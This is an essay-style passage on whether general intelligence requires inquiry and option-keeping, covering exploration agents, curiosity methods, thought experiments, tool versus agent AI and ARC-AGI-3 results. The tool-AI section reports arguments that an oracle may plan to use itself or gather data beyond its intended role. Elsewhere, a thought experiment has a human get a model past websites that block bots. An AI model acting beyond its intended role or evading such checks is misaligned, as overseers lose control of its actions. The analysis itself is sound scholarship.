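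Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Nobody had known whether any agent could be. The proof assumes that the true environment is in Inq's hypothesis space and that Inq doesn't become more farsighted over time. Inq starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. The expected gain from every expedition must therefore shrink to zero, and so must the probability of exploring. By the time exploration becomes rare, Inq can predict the results of every course of action well enough to choose the best one.

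The later theorem applies to Inq because of its guarantee, so in an environment with lasting dangers and no heaven, Inq ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Its exploration rule depends only on how much an expedition would teach it. Under this rule, learning that a lever is fatal can count as much as learning that it is harmless, even though the agent survives to use the knowledge only if the lever is harmless.

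### Curiosity caught by noise

Inq is an idealised agent that would need unlimited computing power. Many practical systems use a simpler form of curiosity, which rewards an agent when its observations differ from its predictions. This leads the agent to explore unfamiliar places, but the agent can also get stuck watching a "noisy TV", a standard example of something that stays unpredictable however long the agent watches.

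Suppose an agent is rewarded for surprise and finds a television that shows one of eight pictures at random at each step. Even a perfect model can only give each picture a probability of 1/8, so every picture brings 3 bits of surprise. A new room might bring 10 bits on the first visit and nothing afterwards. After four steps, the television has provided 12 bits, more reward than the room ever will. The agent could leave at any time, but it has no incentive to.

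A reward for information gain avoids this problem in principle, since the reward disappears once the agent has nothing left to learn about the television. However, information gain is hard to measure in a large neural network. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, review several attempts. In one, Deepak Pathak and colleagues train a network to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. The network can then ignore details unrelated to the agent's actions, such as leaves moving in the wind. But Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, point out that this may fail when the agent causes the noise itself, as it would with a remote control that changed the picture at random.

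Jarrett and colleagues propose judging each outcome in hindsight. Suppose someone bets that a die will land on six and loses. They couldn't have predicted the loss, but the number rolled fully explains it, so they have nothing more to learn about the game.

The agent learns a summary of whatever was unpredictable about an outcome and gets a reward only if it still can't reconstruct the outcome with the summary's help. The summary must leave out anything the agent could have predicted. Otherwise the summary could copy the whole outcome, and the agent would never get the reward that makes it curious. The method improved exploration in difficult Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, played with randomness added to the controls.

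Tinker and colleagues instead reward an agent for what it learns about the hidden state of the world, which is similar to epistemic value in active inference. In their simulated mazes, noise hindered agents that sought prediction errors, but agents with this reward handled it better.

These repairs help an agent tell noise from something it can learn, but they don't make its experiments safer, so an agent that ignores the television may still pull a fatal lever to learn what it does.

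### What safe exploration has to know beforehand

An agent can explore more safely if it judges each action by the worst result it considers possible, or if it penalises actions with very uncertain results. This assumes that the agent's idea of what is possible is roughly right. If it thinks every lever might be fatal, it will never pull one, and its caution won't protect it from a fatal lever that it wrongly considers safe.

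An agent can also try reversible actions first, or take only actions that will probably let it return to where it was. The painting-cleaning machine does something similar when it tests a few square millimetres at the edge. But this test relies on prior knowledge that the solvent won't spread and that the edge resembles the rest of the canvas. In general, an agent needs a partly correct model of its environment to tell which actions it can undo. Practising in a simulator has the same weakness, since the simulator must include the real dangers.

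A third approach is to get help from someone who already knows how to avoid the dangers. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. Like Inq, it explores more when it expects to learn more. They prove that the probability of Mentee handing over to the mentor goes to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. It may do better, because the mentor doesn't have to be an expert at the task. The mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger either, since it may avoid a complicated and fatal sequence of actions just by never thinking to try it.

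Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor, Inq and two other agents that kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of its steps.

In this test the mentor supplied the knowledge the other agents lacked, so the result doesn't show that Mentee could learn about traps safely by itself. Cohen and colleagues guarantee the safety of Mentee's exploration only as far as the mentor is safe. When Mentee acts for itself, it may generalise badly from what it has seen and still destroy itself.

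### No rule for every environment

Leike uses an example from Hutter to show that no policy does well in every environment. An agent has to choose between two doors. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 0 forever and the right door to a reward of 1 forever. In another world, the rewards are swapped. Before it chooses, the agent can't tell which world it is in.

If the agent takes the left door with probability $p$, it is ruined with probability $p$ in one world and $1-p$ in the other, so its chance of ruin is at least 0.5 in one of them. Waiting doesn't help, because in another possible world, waiting ruins the agent. So no rule can guarantee safety in all environments, even if the agent gives up on learning. And in environments where fatal opportunities keep recurring and there is no heaven, a rule that guarantees full learning is certain to lead to disaster.

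Leike proves that if an agent can recover from its mistakes and weighs later rewards in a suitable way, asymptotic optimality makes up for a bad start: the agent's average reward per step catches up with what it would have earned by following the best policy from the beginning. But the agent can't safely check whether its mistakes are recoverable, because it would have to make a serious one to find out.

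General intelligence can't require an agent to learn everything and keep every option open in all environments, because nothing could do that, including people. It could still require the capacity to seek information and the capacity to keep options open, since an agent can have both and still lose options through bad luck. But having these capacities doesn't determine when an agent should use each one. Suppose an agent has an endless supply of levers, each with a 1% chance of being fatal and a 1% chance of tripling its income for good. If it pulls levers quickly until one of these things happens, it has an even chance of each, so its expected income is 1.5 times its current income. An expected utility maximiser that cares only about income will take this gamble, while an agent that puts survival first will refuse it.

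Even when the agent's priorities are settled, the right choice depends on the probabilities, and the agent can't learn all of them by trial and error. People don't either. Cohen and colleagues observe that parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she may break an arm but not her neck, until she knows enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try. An agent that must explore a dangerous world therefore needs some knowledge from sources other than its own experiments, such as its designers, a teacher or other people's records.

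## Whether something that never acts could be generally intelligent

An agent can get much of its knowledge from other people instead of from its own experiments. A system that got all its knowledge from others might never need to act. If such a system could be generally intelligent, then seeking information and keeping options open would not be part of what general intelligence is. Even an imaginary example would show this, as long as it was coherent. But such an example wouldn't necessarily show that intelligence can develop without inquiry, or that capable agents with goals have no reason to inquire.

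### Minds that cannot move

The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined a race of creatures called the Weather Watchers, who live rooted to the ground and have beliefs, hopes and feelings about the weather. They cannot move or signal, and they have no disposition to try.

Strawson was arguing about desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory treats a desire as a disposition to act, so Nora wants tea if she is disposed to get herself some. On this theory, no Weather Watcher could want the sun to come out. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story undermines the theory.

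Suppose one of the Weather Watchers forecasts rain better than any meteorologist. Nothing it observes can change what it does, so information always has zero value to it, as decision theory measures value. It also has no options to lose. This case is not a counterexample to the instrumental requirement, because neither inquiry nor caution would serve the creature's goals.

Grünbaum and Overgaard (2007), in *What do Weather Watchers See?*, reply that nobody can perceive objects in space without experiencing their own voluntary movements. One reason to think so is that seeing a house as solid involves expecting its back to come into view if you walk round it, and a creature that had never moved might have no such expectations. If they are right, Strawson's creatures could not see the weather in the way he describes. But Grünbaum and Overgaard call these movements a kind of agency and deny that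 they are actions, so their argument doesn't show that a perceiver must be able to run experiments. It also doesn't apply to a creature that thinks only about numbers.

A more realistic case is a mathematician who becomes completely paralysed. She may still hear, remember and prove theorems. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends only on an agent's actions, so it gives her the same score as a stone, though she is plainly more intelligent than one. A defender of the measure has to apply it to what she would do if she could move again, and it then measures a capacity rather than her actual behaviour.

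Her case doesn't count against the developmental requirement, because she explored the world for years before the accident. But the Weather Watchers do, if they are possible, because they became intelligent without ever doing an experiment.

### What counts as an unused capacity

A capacity can exist without anyone using it. A pianist still has the ability to play when there is no piano in the room, and the mathematician may still have the capacity to seek information even though she has no way to use it.

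This reply can prove too much. Milligan discusses a similar problem about desire in *Whimsical Desires*. If we can imagine any conditions we like, anyone with a desire counts as disposed to act on it, because they would act if they were able to. By that standard, even a stone has the capacity to seek information, because it would if someone rebuilt it as a robot.

In *Mental Reality*, Strawson faces the same difficulty when he defines a mental being as one capable of experience. He wants to include people in dreamless sleep, so he requires only that the being already has all the equipment for experience and would have experiences if suitably stimulated. He admits that this leaves open what the being may need from outside.

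Similarly, we could say that a system has the capacity for inquiry if it lacks only a way to carry out its choices. The mathematician has this capacity, because she could start asking good questions as soon as surgeons connected her brain to a keyboard. The stone doesn't, because whoever rebuilt it would have to supply all the intelligence.

This rule separates working out what to do from doing it. The mathematician can still work out which experiment would settle a question and which steps nobody could undo. A Weather Watcher might also wonder whether clouds form behind a nearby hill, and realise that a view from the top would settle the question. If it could never have a thought of this kind about anything, it would be hard to call it generally intelligent, because imagining what evidence would show and noticing that a step is irreversible are both ordinary reasoning about consequences.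 There is therefore a good case that general intelligence includes the ability to make these judgements, but a much weaker case that it includes the means to act on them.

### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its builders have written a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length, and the machine finds the current conversation in its memory and prints the reply. If the other person can choose among 1,000 messages at each turn, there are $10^{60}$ possible conversations of 20 turns, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Nobody could build this machine, but Block thought the idea was coherent and that the machine would have no intelligence of its own, because its builders had done all the thinking.

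Strawson describes a much simpler machine that also behaves well without working anything out. It sorts discs from square plates by passing them over a round hole and a square one. If the round hole is 10.5 centimetres across and the square hole has 10-centimetre sides, a disc that just fits the round hole is too wide for the square one. A plate that just fits the square hole is about 14 centimetres from corner to corner, so it can't drop through the round one. Strawson mentions the philosopher Frank Jackson's suggestion that we might tell which machines have some claim to intelligence by looking at how they process information inside.

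A lookup table can include physical actions as well as replies. For a painting that nobody has tested, the entry could be "swab the edge", and the next entry could depend on the colour of the swab. A machine with this table would behave exactly like one that had worked out why testing was wise. Legg and Hutter's measure would give the two machines the same score, because they follow the same policy.

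Anyone who accepts that score must call the table intelligent, although it never learned anything. This would refute the developmental requirement, at least for the table itself. If Block is right, good performance is not enough for intelligence, so showing that an agent performs badly without the two capacities doesn't by itself show that they are part of intelligence. On either view, the table doesn't refute the constitutive requirement, because it does seek information, but it shows that behaving like an inquirer may not be enough for intelligence.

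### Learning by intervening

Legg and Hutter's definition provides one argument that intelligence requires some inquiry. For example, an agent might face either of two equally complex environments, each lasting 100 rounds. In the first, the left lever gives a reward of 0.01 per pull and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, the rewards are swapped. An agent that ignores its rewards and always pulls left gets a total reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. An agent that starts on the left and switches if it gets nothing receives 1 and 0.99. Losses like this lower an agent's score, but they count against its intelligence only if we define intelligence by performance.

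Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues draw on neuroscience and philosophy to make a more ambitious argument. In *Generating meaning*, they compare generative AI with living organisms. An organism needs a model that lets it predict and control what it will sense when it acts. Because it keeps intervening in the world, it also keeps testing that model. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that these tests are "essential to the development of genuine understanding", which is a claim about how understanding develops.

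In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) write that much of an organism's learning depends on action. People usually move their eyes before they see something new. Organisms choose many of their own experiences, and even a child who seems to be passively watching a teacher has goals and is taking part in a social situation. Simple organisms can use signals about their own movements to distinguish the effects of those movements from other events. Pezzulo and colleagues contrast this with an AI system that reads a book about carpentry, and ask whether it could know from the book how to make a chair.

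Observation alone can seriously test a model. Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return in about 1758. He couldn't change the comet's path, but its failure to appear would have counted against his theory. The physics he relied on drew partly on experiments, but other people had done most of them.

Some rival theories can be told apart only by intervening, as with the pump and the lamp, but a learner can rely on a report of someone else's experiment. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that someone must intervene than to the claim that every intelligent system must.

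Pezzulo and colleagues partly accept this in their 2025 article. They allow that agency may be unnecessary if a dataset is large and varied enough, but they worry that a system trained only on human records can't go beyond what humans know and express. Such a system may still be able to produce new ideas by combining those records. If one laboratory reports that a chemical thins the blood and another reports that thinner blood relieves a disease, a reader of both reports could suggest a treatment that neither laboratory had thought of. Someone would still have to try the treatment to find out whether it works.

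*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) extends the biological argument, claiming that early mechanisms for prediction and control support the later development of reasoning, planning and imagination. This is evidence about how animals come to think, but it doesn't rule out other routes. *Active inference goes to school* likewise criticises language models for not learning actively, but accepts that we can't rule out disembodied systems achieving understanding in some sense.

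### Acting without a body

An agent can act without a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, makes predictions, understands causes and learns from experience. They argue that a purely digital agent could meet all four conditions. Its symbols would need to be grounded, that is, to have consistent meanings tied to something outside the symbols.

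In one thought experiment, a language model on a server must earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It searches the web for work, writes its own software, sells code fixes or data processing, and compares how much each method earns. A cooperative human transfers money for it and gets past websites that block bots, but the model has to come up with all the ideas.

This agent has no body, but it acts all the time and seeks information whenever it tries a new way of earning money, so it is not an example of intelligence without action. A passive learner can learn some causal facts from other people's experiments, so Ma and Narayanan's claim that an agent needs interaction to learn about causes is too strong in general.

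Their argument is better support for the claim that intelligence doesn't require a body than for the claim that it requires grounding or interaction. They choose the four properties so that anything with all of them counts as intelligent. If a digital agent could have all four, a body isn't necessary. But this doesn't show that every intelligent system must have all four, so interaction could be necessary for one of the properties without being necessary for intelligence.

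Some supporters of active learning agree that it doesn't need a physical body. Pezzulo and colleagues give the example of a digital sports coach that learns which advice helps athletes most. *Small steps for mankind* goes further and calls simulated agents "embodied" because they meet formal conditions such as having a way to perceive their surroundings. So part of the disagreement about embodiment is over how to use the word.

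### Whether agents outdo tools

A tool AI answers questions or suggests plans and leaves people to carry them out. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the idea, used Google Maps as an example, since it scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. In his description, a tool and an agent can both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool explains the result to a person while the agent carries out the action.

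Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outdo tools, partly for economic reasons. If a human check takes half the time of every automated trade, no improvement to the rest of the system can make trades more than twice as fast.

The other part of the argument is that agents learn better because they can choose their own data and computations. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat needs more pictures of cats, and an agent could find some. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip anything, so a record of its movements teaches a learner very little about gripping. An arm that keeps building on its best attempt can improve. Human records also leave out mistakes that people rarely make, so programs that learn Go only from human games can respond badly to terrible strategies.

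Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can act like a tool by only answering questions, so it loses nothing by having more choices. He adds that the agent needs enough experience to learn when its actions aren't helping. Even if the proof is correct, it only compares the two, and doesn't show that a tool can't be generally intelligent.

Gwern made this argument before large language models such as GPT-3 existed. He has since added that GPT-3 could imitate agents very well, although it had learned only by predicting text from a fixed collection. He takes this as a sign that planning could appear inside a tool. GPT-3's success also suggests that a system can gain broad abilities from data it didn't choose, which readers of his original argument might not have expected.

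Developers have nevertheless turned language models into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book warning about advanced AI, says companies are doing this because their users want it. Gwern's prediction about what people would want to build has held up well. Ma and Narayanan cite models that use software tools or alternate between reasoning and acting as evidence that interaction improves performance. But many of these agents learned much of what they know from fixed collections of text, so their success doesn't show that a system has to choose its own data to become broadly capable.

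### An oracle and its experimenters

An oracle is a system that only answers questions. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a version called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give the uncertainty of each answer.

Scientists also need experiments, and someone would have to choose them. Imagine that a conservator asks an oracle about the solvent for cleaning paintings. Using the cleaning machine's figures, the oracle says that the paint has a 5% chance of being soluble, and that a clean swab, which has a 90.5% chance, would lower this to about 0.3%. If a cleaned painting is worth 10, a ruined one costs 100 and leaving the painting alone is worth nothing, then wiping it immediately is worth

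$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$$

Swabbing first, and wiping only if the swab is clean, is worth about 8.8. The conservator or a ten-line program could do this arithmetic. The oracle supplied nearly all the knowledge needed to choose a test, although it never chose to run one.

If the conservator asks "Which test should I do?" and always follows the answer, the oracle chooses the experiments and she carries them out. If she chooses them herself, the oracle is a passive learner and depends on her to investigate the right things. In both cases, the oracle and the conservator together seek information. Without someone to do experiments for it, an oracle could not answer questions like the one about the pump and the lamp, however well it reasoned.

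It may be hard to keep a powerful oracle from making such choices. *Tools want to become agents* notes that if someone asks an AI system for the best plan for achieving a goal, the plan may well include using the system itself, since it is one of the most useful resources available. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a program with a sophisticated way of searching for answers may start to plan the search, including which data to gather. The program would then be planning how to seek information, even if its designers meant it only to answer questions.

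An oracle like Scientist AI could be generally intelligent without being able to carry out its own experiments. But if it couldn't say which experiments are worth doing, it would be missing an important part of science, so it's a poor counterexample to the claim that a general intelligence must be able to judge this.

### Choosing what to compute

Even a system that never affects the outside world may choose what to think about. Suppose the paralysed mathematician wants to know whether 8,633 is prime. She decides which divisions to try, and eventually finds that it equals 89 × 97. A real thinker has to work this out, whereas an ideal Bayesian agent would have known it from the start, because it follows from the rules of arithmetic.

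We can value a computation in the same way as a test. Say a chess program has found a move with an estimated value of 5. Another move has an estimated value of 4, but one more second of search has an even chance of revising that to 8 or to 0. Stopping now is worth 5. Searching first is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, so the program should keep searching if using the extra second reduces that value by less than 1.5. Some of the neural networks that Gwern describes make a similar choice about how long to work on each problem. A penalty for each step encourages them to stop once they have a good answer.

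Gwern also counts attention as a kind of action, where attention means that a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. This seems too broad. If every calculation that depends on its input is an action, then nearly every program acts, and we learn very little from the claim that intelligence requires action. It would be more useful to count a computation as inquiry only when the system chooses it for what it is likely to reveal. The mathematician and the chess program meet this standard, but a calculator that follows the same steps every time doesn't.

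The Weather Watchers may meet it as well. Milligan explains that Strawson is concerned with publicly visible action, as opposed to mental arithmetic. Strawson later argued that people perform few mental actions of any kind. In *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, Seli (2017) explains that on this view people don't intentionally control the results of their thinking, and their only mental actions are acts of will and preparing the mind to receive thoughts. But someone who can prepare to think about one question instead of another can still choose what to investigate.

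A person can also keep or lose options while only thinking. For example, if she is solving a puzzle in her head and can remember only two partial solutions at a time, she has to decide which ones to forget, and she may never recover a good one that she drops.

If inquiry includes inner inquiry, a general intelligence that never inquires would have to be something like an oracle that runs the same fixed calculation on every question. It might still answer well on many subjects, but it would waste computation on easy questions and run out of steps on hard ones. This would count heavily against it if intelligence includes efficiency, and less if only the range of correct answers matters.

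Thinking can't replace inquiry into the outside world. Given enough time, the mathematician can work out anything that follows from what she already knows, but if that knowledge doesn't determine whether the paint on a particular canvas will dissolve, she can't find out by thinking. Counting computation as inquiry therefore makes the constitutive requirement easier to defend only by weakening it, since choosing what to think about is then enough to satisfy it.

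### Arguing from one example

Many arguments for necessity start from humans, the only known general intelligences, who learn by acting. In a July 2026 preprint, Bakshi tries to avoid relying on this one example by requiring each proposed constraint on general intelligence to have support from at least two independent research traditions. The preprint lists 23 constraints, reduced from 30 candidates, and examines only six in detail.

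Bakshi's main sources of evidence are AI research, anthropology, law and economics. The legal argument about symbol grounding, for example, is that an agent whose symbols have no connection to the shared world couldn't be a witness or sign a contract. This describes what courts need from people and other participants. Anthropology, law and economics all mainly study humans, so their agreement provides one example of general intelligence rather than several independent ones.

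The comparison with other animals has a similar weakness. Brains use energy, and evolution would not favour a brain that never affected the animal's behaviour. We should therefore expect to find no Weather Watchers in nature even if they are possible, so their absence is almost no evidence that they are impossible.

Ma and Narayanan also reject the inference from existing organisms. They see survival as a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and suggest that a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could require the same intelligence. No one has shown this yet, but the human example can't rule it out.

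The table shows how the cases bear on the three senses in which general intelligence might require seeking information and keeping options open.

| Case | Part of what intelligence is | Needed to acquire intelligence | Serves a capable agent's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Watchers | Threatened if it means being able to act, but not if it means judging what evidence would show and what nobody could undo | Threatened, if such creatures are possible and inner inquiry doesn't count | Not threatened, because nothing they learn could change what they do |
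| Paralysed mathematician | Threatened only if it means being able to act | Not threatened, because she explored before her accident | Not threatened, because she would inquire if she could |
| Block's lookup table | Not threatened, because the table can include tests and precautions | Threatened only if the table counts as intelligent | Not threatened, because it tests and takes precautions where its builders found them useful |
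| Oracle that only predicts | Threatened if it means running its own experiments, but not if it means judging which are worth running | Threatened if the system must do its own inquiry, but not if other people's counts | Not threatened, because the oracle has no goals |
| Digital agent without a body | Not threatened, because it acts | Not threatened, because it learns by interacting | Not threatened, because it tries new methods to earn more |

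## What experiments on AI systems and people show

A neural network could in principle learn when to run an experiment from people's records. Researchers have tested whether this works in practice, and how well AI systems and people explore when nobody tells them the rules. They have done less work on keeping options open, and some experiments that seem to test it measure something else.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

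In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained agents only on recordings of an expert program. In each recording, the expert faced a system of five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. It had five turns to set variables to a high or low value and see how the others changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention for that goal. The agents learned to predict the expert's actions and had no influence over which recordings they saw.

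In every recording, D had no influence on E, directly or through other variables. The researchers then let the agents act on new systems in which E depended mainly on D. The agents tested the variables and used what they found to raise E, earning close to the highest possible reward. Their choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simple rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest E.

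The agents had to be able to act in the new systems to do well. They did much worse when the researchers removed the five experimental turns from both training and testing, or replaced them with turns in which the agents only watched.

The agents learned passively, but the recordings they learned from included the expert's interventions and their results. Their data were therefore not purely observational, so the pump and lamp argument doesn't apply to them. The experiment shows that a system can learn a policy for seeking information without ever having sought any. This is evidence against the developmental requirement for that one skill, though these agents were far from generally intelligent.

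The expert's experiments were also easy to copy. The expert started with a random variable and went through the others in order, so an agent could memorize the sequence. In a second version, a cue marked which five of the ten variables mattered. The agents correctly tested combinations of variables that they had never seen the expert test, but scientists usually have to work out for themselves which variables are relevant.

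The agents also needed varied recordings. The main experiment used 1,277 different patterns of influence among the variables. With 428 patterns, the agents did less well on new systems, and with 195 they did poorly.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In their game, the model earned a reward for choosing an object that was unique in colour, shape or texture, but it wasn't told which of the three counted. It could change one feature of an object and test whether choosing that object earned the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples covering only two of the features. The model could still identify the third feature as the one that counted, but only if the examples included explanations of the results or step-by-step reasoning. It chose its actions from a short list, and the researchers had selected the best of ten prompts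 by testing them on the two features in the examples.

The model did worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it had found the answer. Stopping early is more efficient than completing a fixed series of tests, but it left fewer failed experiments in the examples for the model to learn from. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also learn actively, by interacting, to develop more reliable strategies than models that only learn passively.

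### A test without instructions

The best-known test of exploration in current AI systems is *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a collection of small computer games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move. It has to discover what the controls do, how objects behave and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what it learned in earlier ones. The designers tried to avoid anything that requires language or specialist knowledge.

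In the first two versions of the ARC-AGI test, the solver received examples of a transformation and had to infer the rule. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes these versions as measuring "passive fluid intelligence". A system could do well on them without choosing any of its data.

ARC-AGI-3 scores a system by how few actions it needs. If a reference person completed a level in $h$ actions and the system took $a$, its score for the level is

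$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the bonus for beating the person. A system that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total. A system that completed the first level of every game in twice the reference number of actions, and no other levels, would score about 1.7%. Exploratory actions count like any others, so the system has to judge whether an experiment is worth a move.

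The foundation says that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it on their first encounter. A typical person might not complete them all. The reference person for each level is roughly the middle performer among those who finished it, so the standard leaves out people who got stuck.

These are the best scores on the 55 games that the foundation uses to test companies' models and doesn't publish:

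| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from the April version of the foundation's paper, and the July figure from its page on Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 62.7%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports the 99.9%. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information the model can keep from one turn to the next.

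A system could score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the reference person, or by playing most games very efficiently and failing the rest. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says in a statement on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### Remembering what an experiment showed

Both September scores are Astra's. Between turns, the standard harness kept only the notes that Astra saved, while OpenAI's harness also kept the model's internal reasoning. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness with reasoning effort at its maximum.

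OpenAI had reported a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model's score tripled when the harness retained its reasoning and condensed its long history of moves.

These results suggest that the models lost many points by forgetting what their experiments had shown, as well as by choosing bad experiments. Good's theorem doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that an agent will use whatever it learns, and an observation has no value for a decision if the agent has forgotten it by then.

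Memory can't explain every failure. Before the launch, the foundation tried Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built using a few of the public games. Outside those games, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The low scores in March were therefore weak evidence that language models couldn't explore, but a better harness didn't make the model good at exploring in general.

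### What success on ARC-AGI-3 shows

A player can't win these games without finding out how they work, so a high score is good evidence that a system can seek information in games of this kind. But a high score doesn't show whether general intelligence requires seeking information, because the designers made exploration part of the test. They consider it one of four components of agentic intelligence, along with modelling the environment, setting goals and planning. A system that answered questions brilliantly but never acted would score zero, and people who consider such a system generally intelligent would object that the test measures something else.

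The scores give some support to the instrumental reading. The foundation's standard prompt includes the sentence "Your goal is to win" and offers no reward for curiosity. The models explored anyway, presumably because they couldn't win without exploring.

Astra does not show that passive data are enough for this ability, because it learned actively for part of its training. OpenAI says that Astra is the product of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Pretraining mostly means learning to predict a fixed collection of data, but in reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks and learns from the rewards, so its actions affect the data it learns from.

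The scores don't show that active training was necessary either. Reinforcement learning may have taught Astra to explore, or Astra may have already learned this from text and reinforcement learning made it more reliable. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same harness and amount of reasoning. Comparing Astra with an older model can't settle this, because the two differ in many other ways.

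A company could also train a model on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns about this and says it probably happened, deliberately or not, with the first two versions of the test. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' number code for colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code or named the test. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones to make such preparation less useful. A model that had practised on many similar games would still have to explore each new one, but its success would be weaker evidence of how it would explore a laboratory or a foreign city. By Chollet's measure, it would also be less intelligent than a model that reached the same score with less practice.

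Simple programs have done surprisingly well by exploring systematically. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a method that maps the states it has reached and uses visual cues to decide what to try next. It did much better than the leading language models of the time. The winner of a 2025 competition on preview games was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58%, which isn't comparable with later scores because the games were different. The foundation says that the top two entries explored as much as possible to try to find a winning combination. Evidently, an agent can seek information to some extent without much other intelligence.

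### How people and models explore the same games

A record of moves doesn't show why a player made them. Someone who keeps pushing a block may be testing an idea, carrying out a plan or repeating a mistake. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to think aloud while they played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. They collected 144 completed games from 64 people and compared them with 119 successful runs by language models in three harnesses.

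They classified the purpose of each stretch of play:

| Purpose | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 47.2% | 57.1% |
| Getting information | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Both | 28.4% | 30.5% |

People sought information in 37.5% of their actions, and models did in 42.4% of theirs. Both usually did so while also pursuing a goal. For example, one player trying to connect some shapes said they would "try and see what happens". This is closer to the bandit problem, where an agent learns about an act by taking it, than to a process where an agent finishes its research before acting.

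About half of people's information-seeking tested a specific idea, as did about half of the models'. For example, one person guessed that a yellow pattern caused teleportation, drew the pattern and checked where the character ended up. People also explored without a hypothesis, as when a player clicked on some new purple objects just to see what they did. Such exploration made up 40.6% of people's information-seeking and 10.7% of the models'. But 35.5% of the models' information-seeking combined several purposes, while almost none of the people's did. If all these cases included exploring without a hypothesis, such exploration would make up a slightly larger share of the models' information-seeking than of people's.

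The study has other limits. Liu and colleagues used a language model to assign the labels. One author checked 30 stretches of play and agreed with every label, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. The study also encouraged people and models to explore, since the instructions told people they needed to experiment and one of the three harnesses had hypothesis testing built in.

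The comparison also covers only successful runs. If players who failed spent as much effort getting information, the amount of exploration wouldn't explain success. What players chose to explore, or how well they used the results, might matter more. To find out, we would need the same kind of record for players who failed.

### Knowing when evidence is missing

A system that experiments when its instructions or harness require it to may not recognise on its own that it needs more evidence. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) proposes a way to test this. The paper reports no results, but its proposal is useful because it separates abilities that most tests mix together.

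An epistemic action improves the basis for a later choice without directly advancing the task. For example, turning a whole Rubik's Cube to see another face moves no piece relative to any other. An agent might also ask a question, redraw a confusing table or change one condition to see what happens.

An agent's software determines which of these actions it can take. Like the paralysed mathematician, an agent that can search documents but not run an experiment may fail to inquire because of its tools rather than a lack of intelligence.

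In the proposed test, the researchers would give the same model the same task under two conditions. In one, they would tell it which epistemic action to take. In the other, they would make the action available without saying when to use it. If a model solved 90% of the tasks when told what to check and 40% when left to decide, its main weakness would be in recognising what it needed to know, since it could use the information once it had it.

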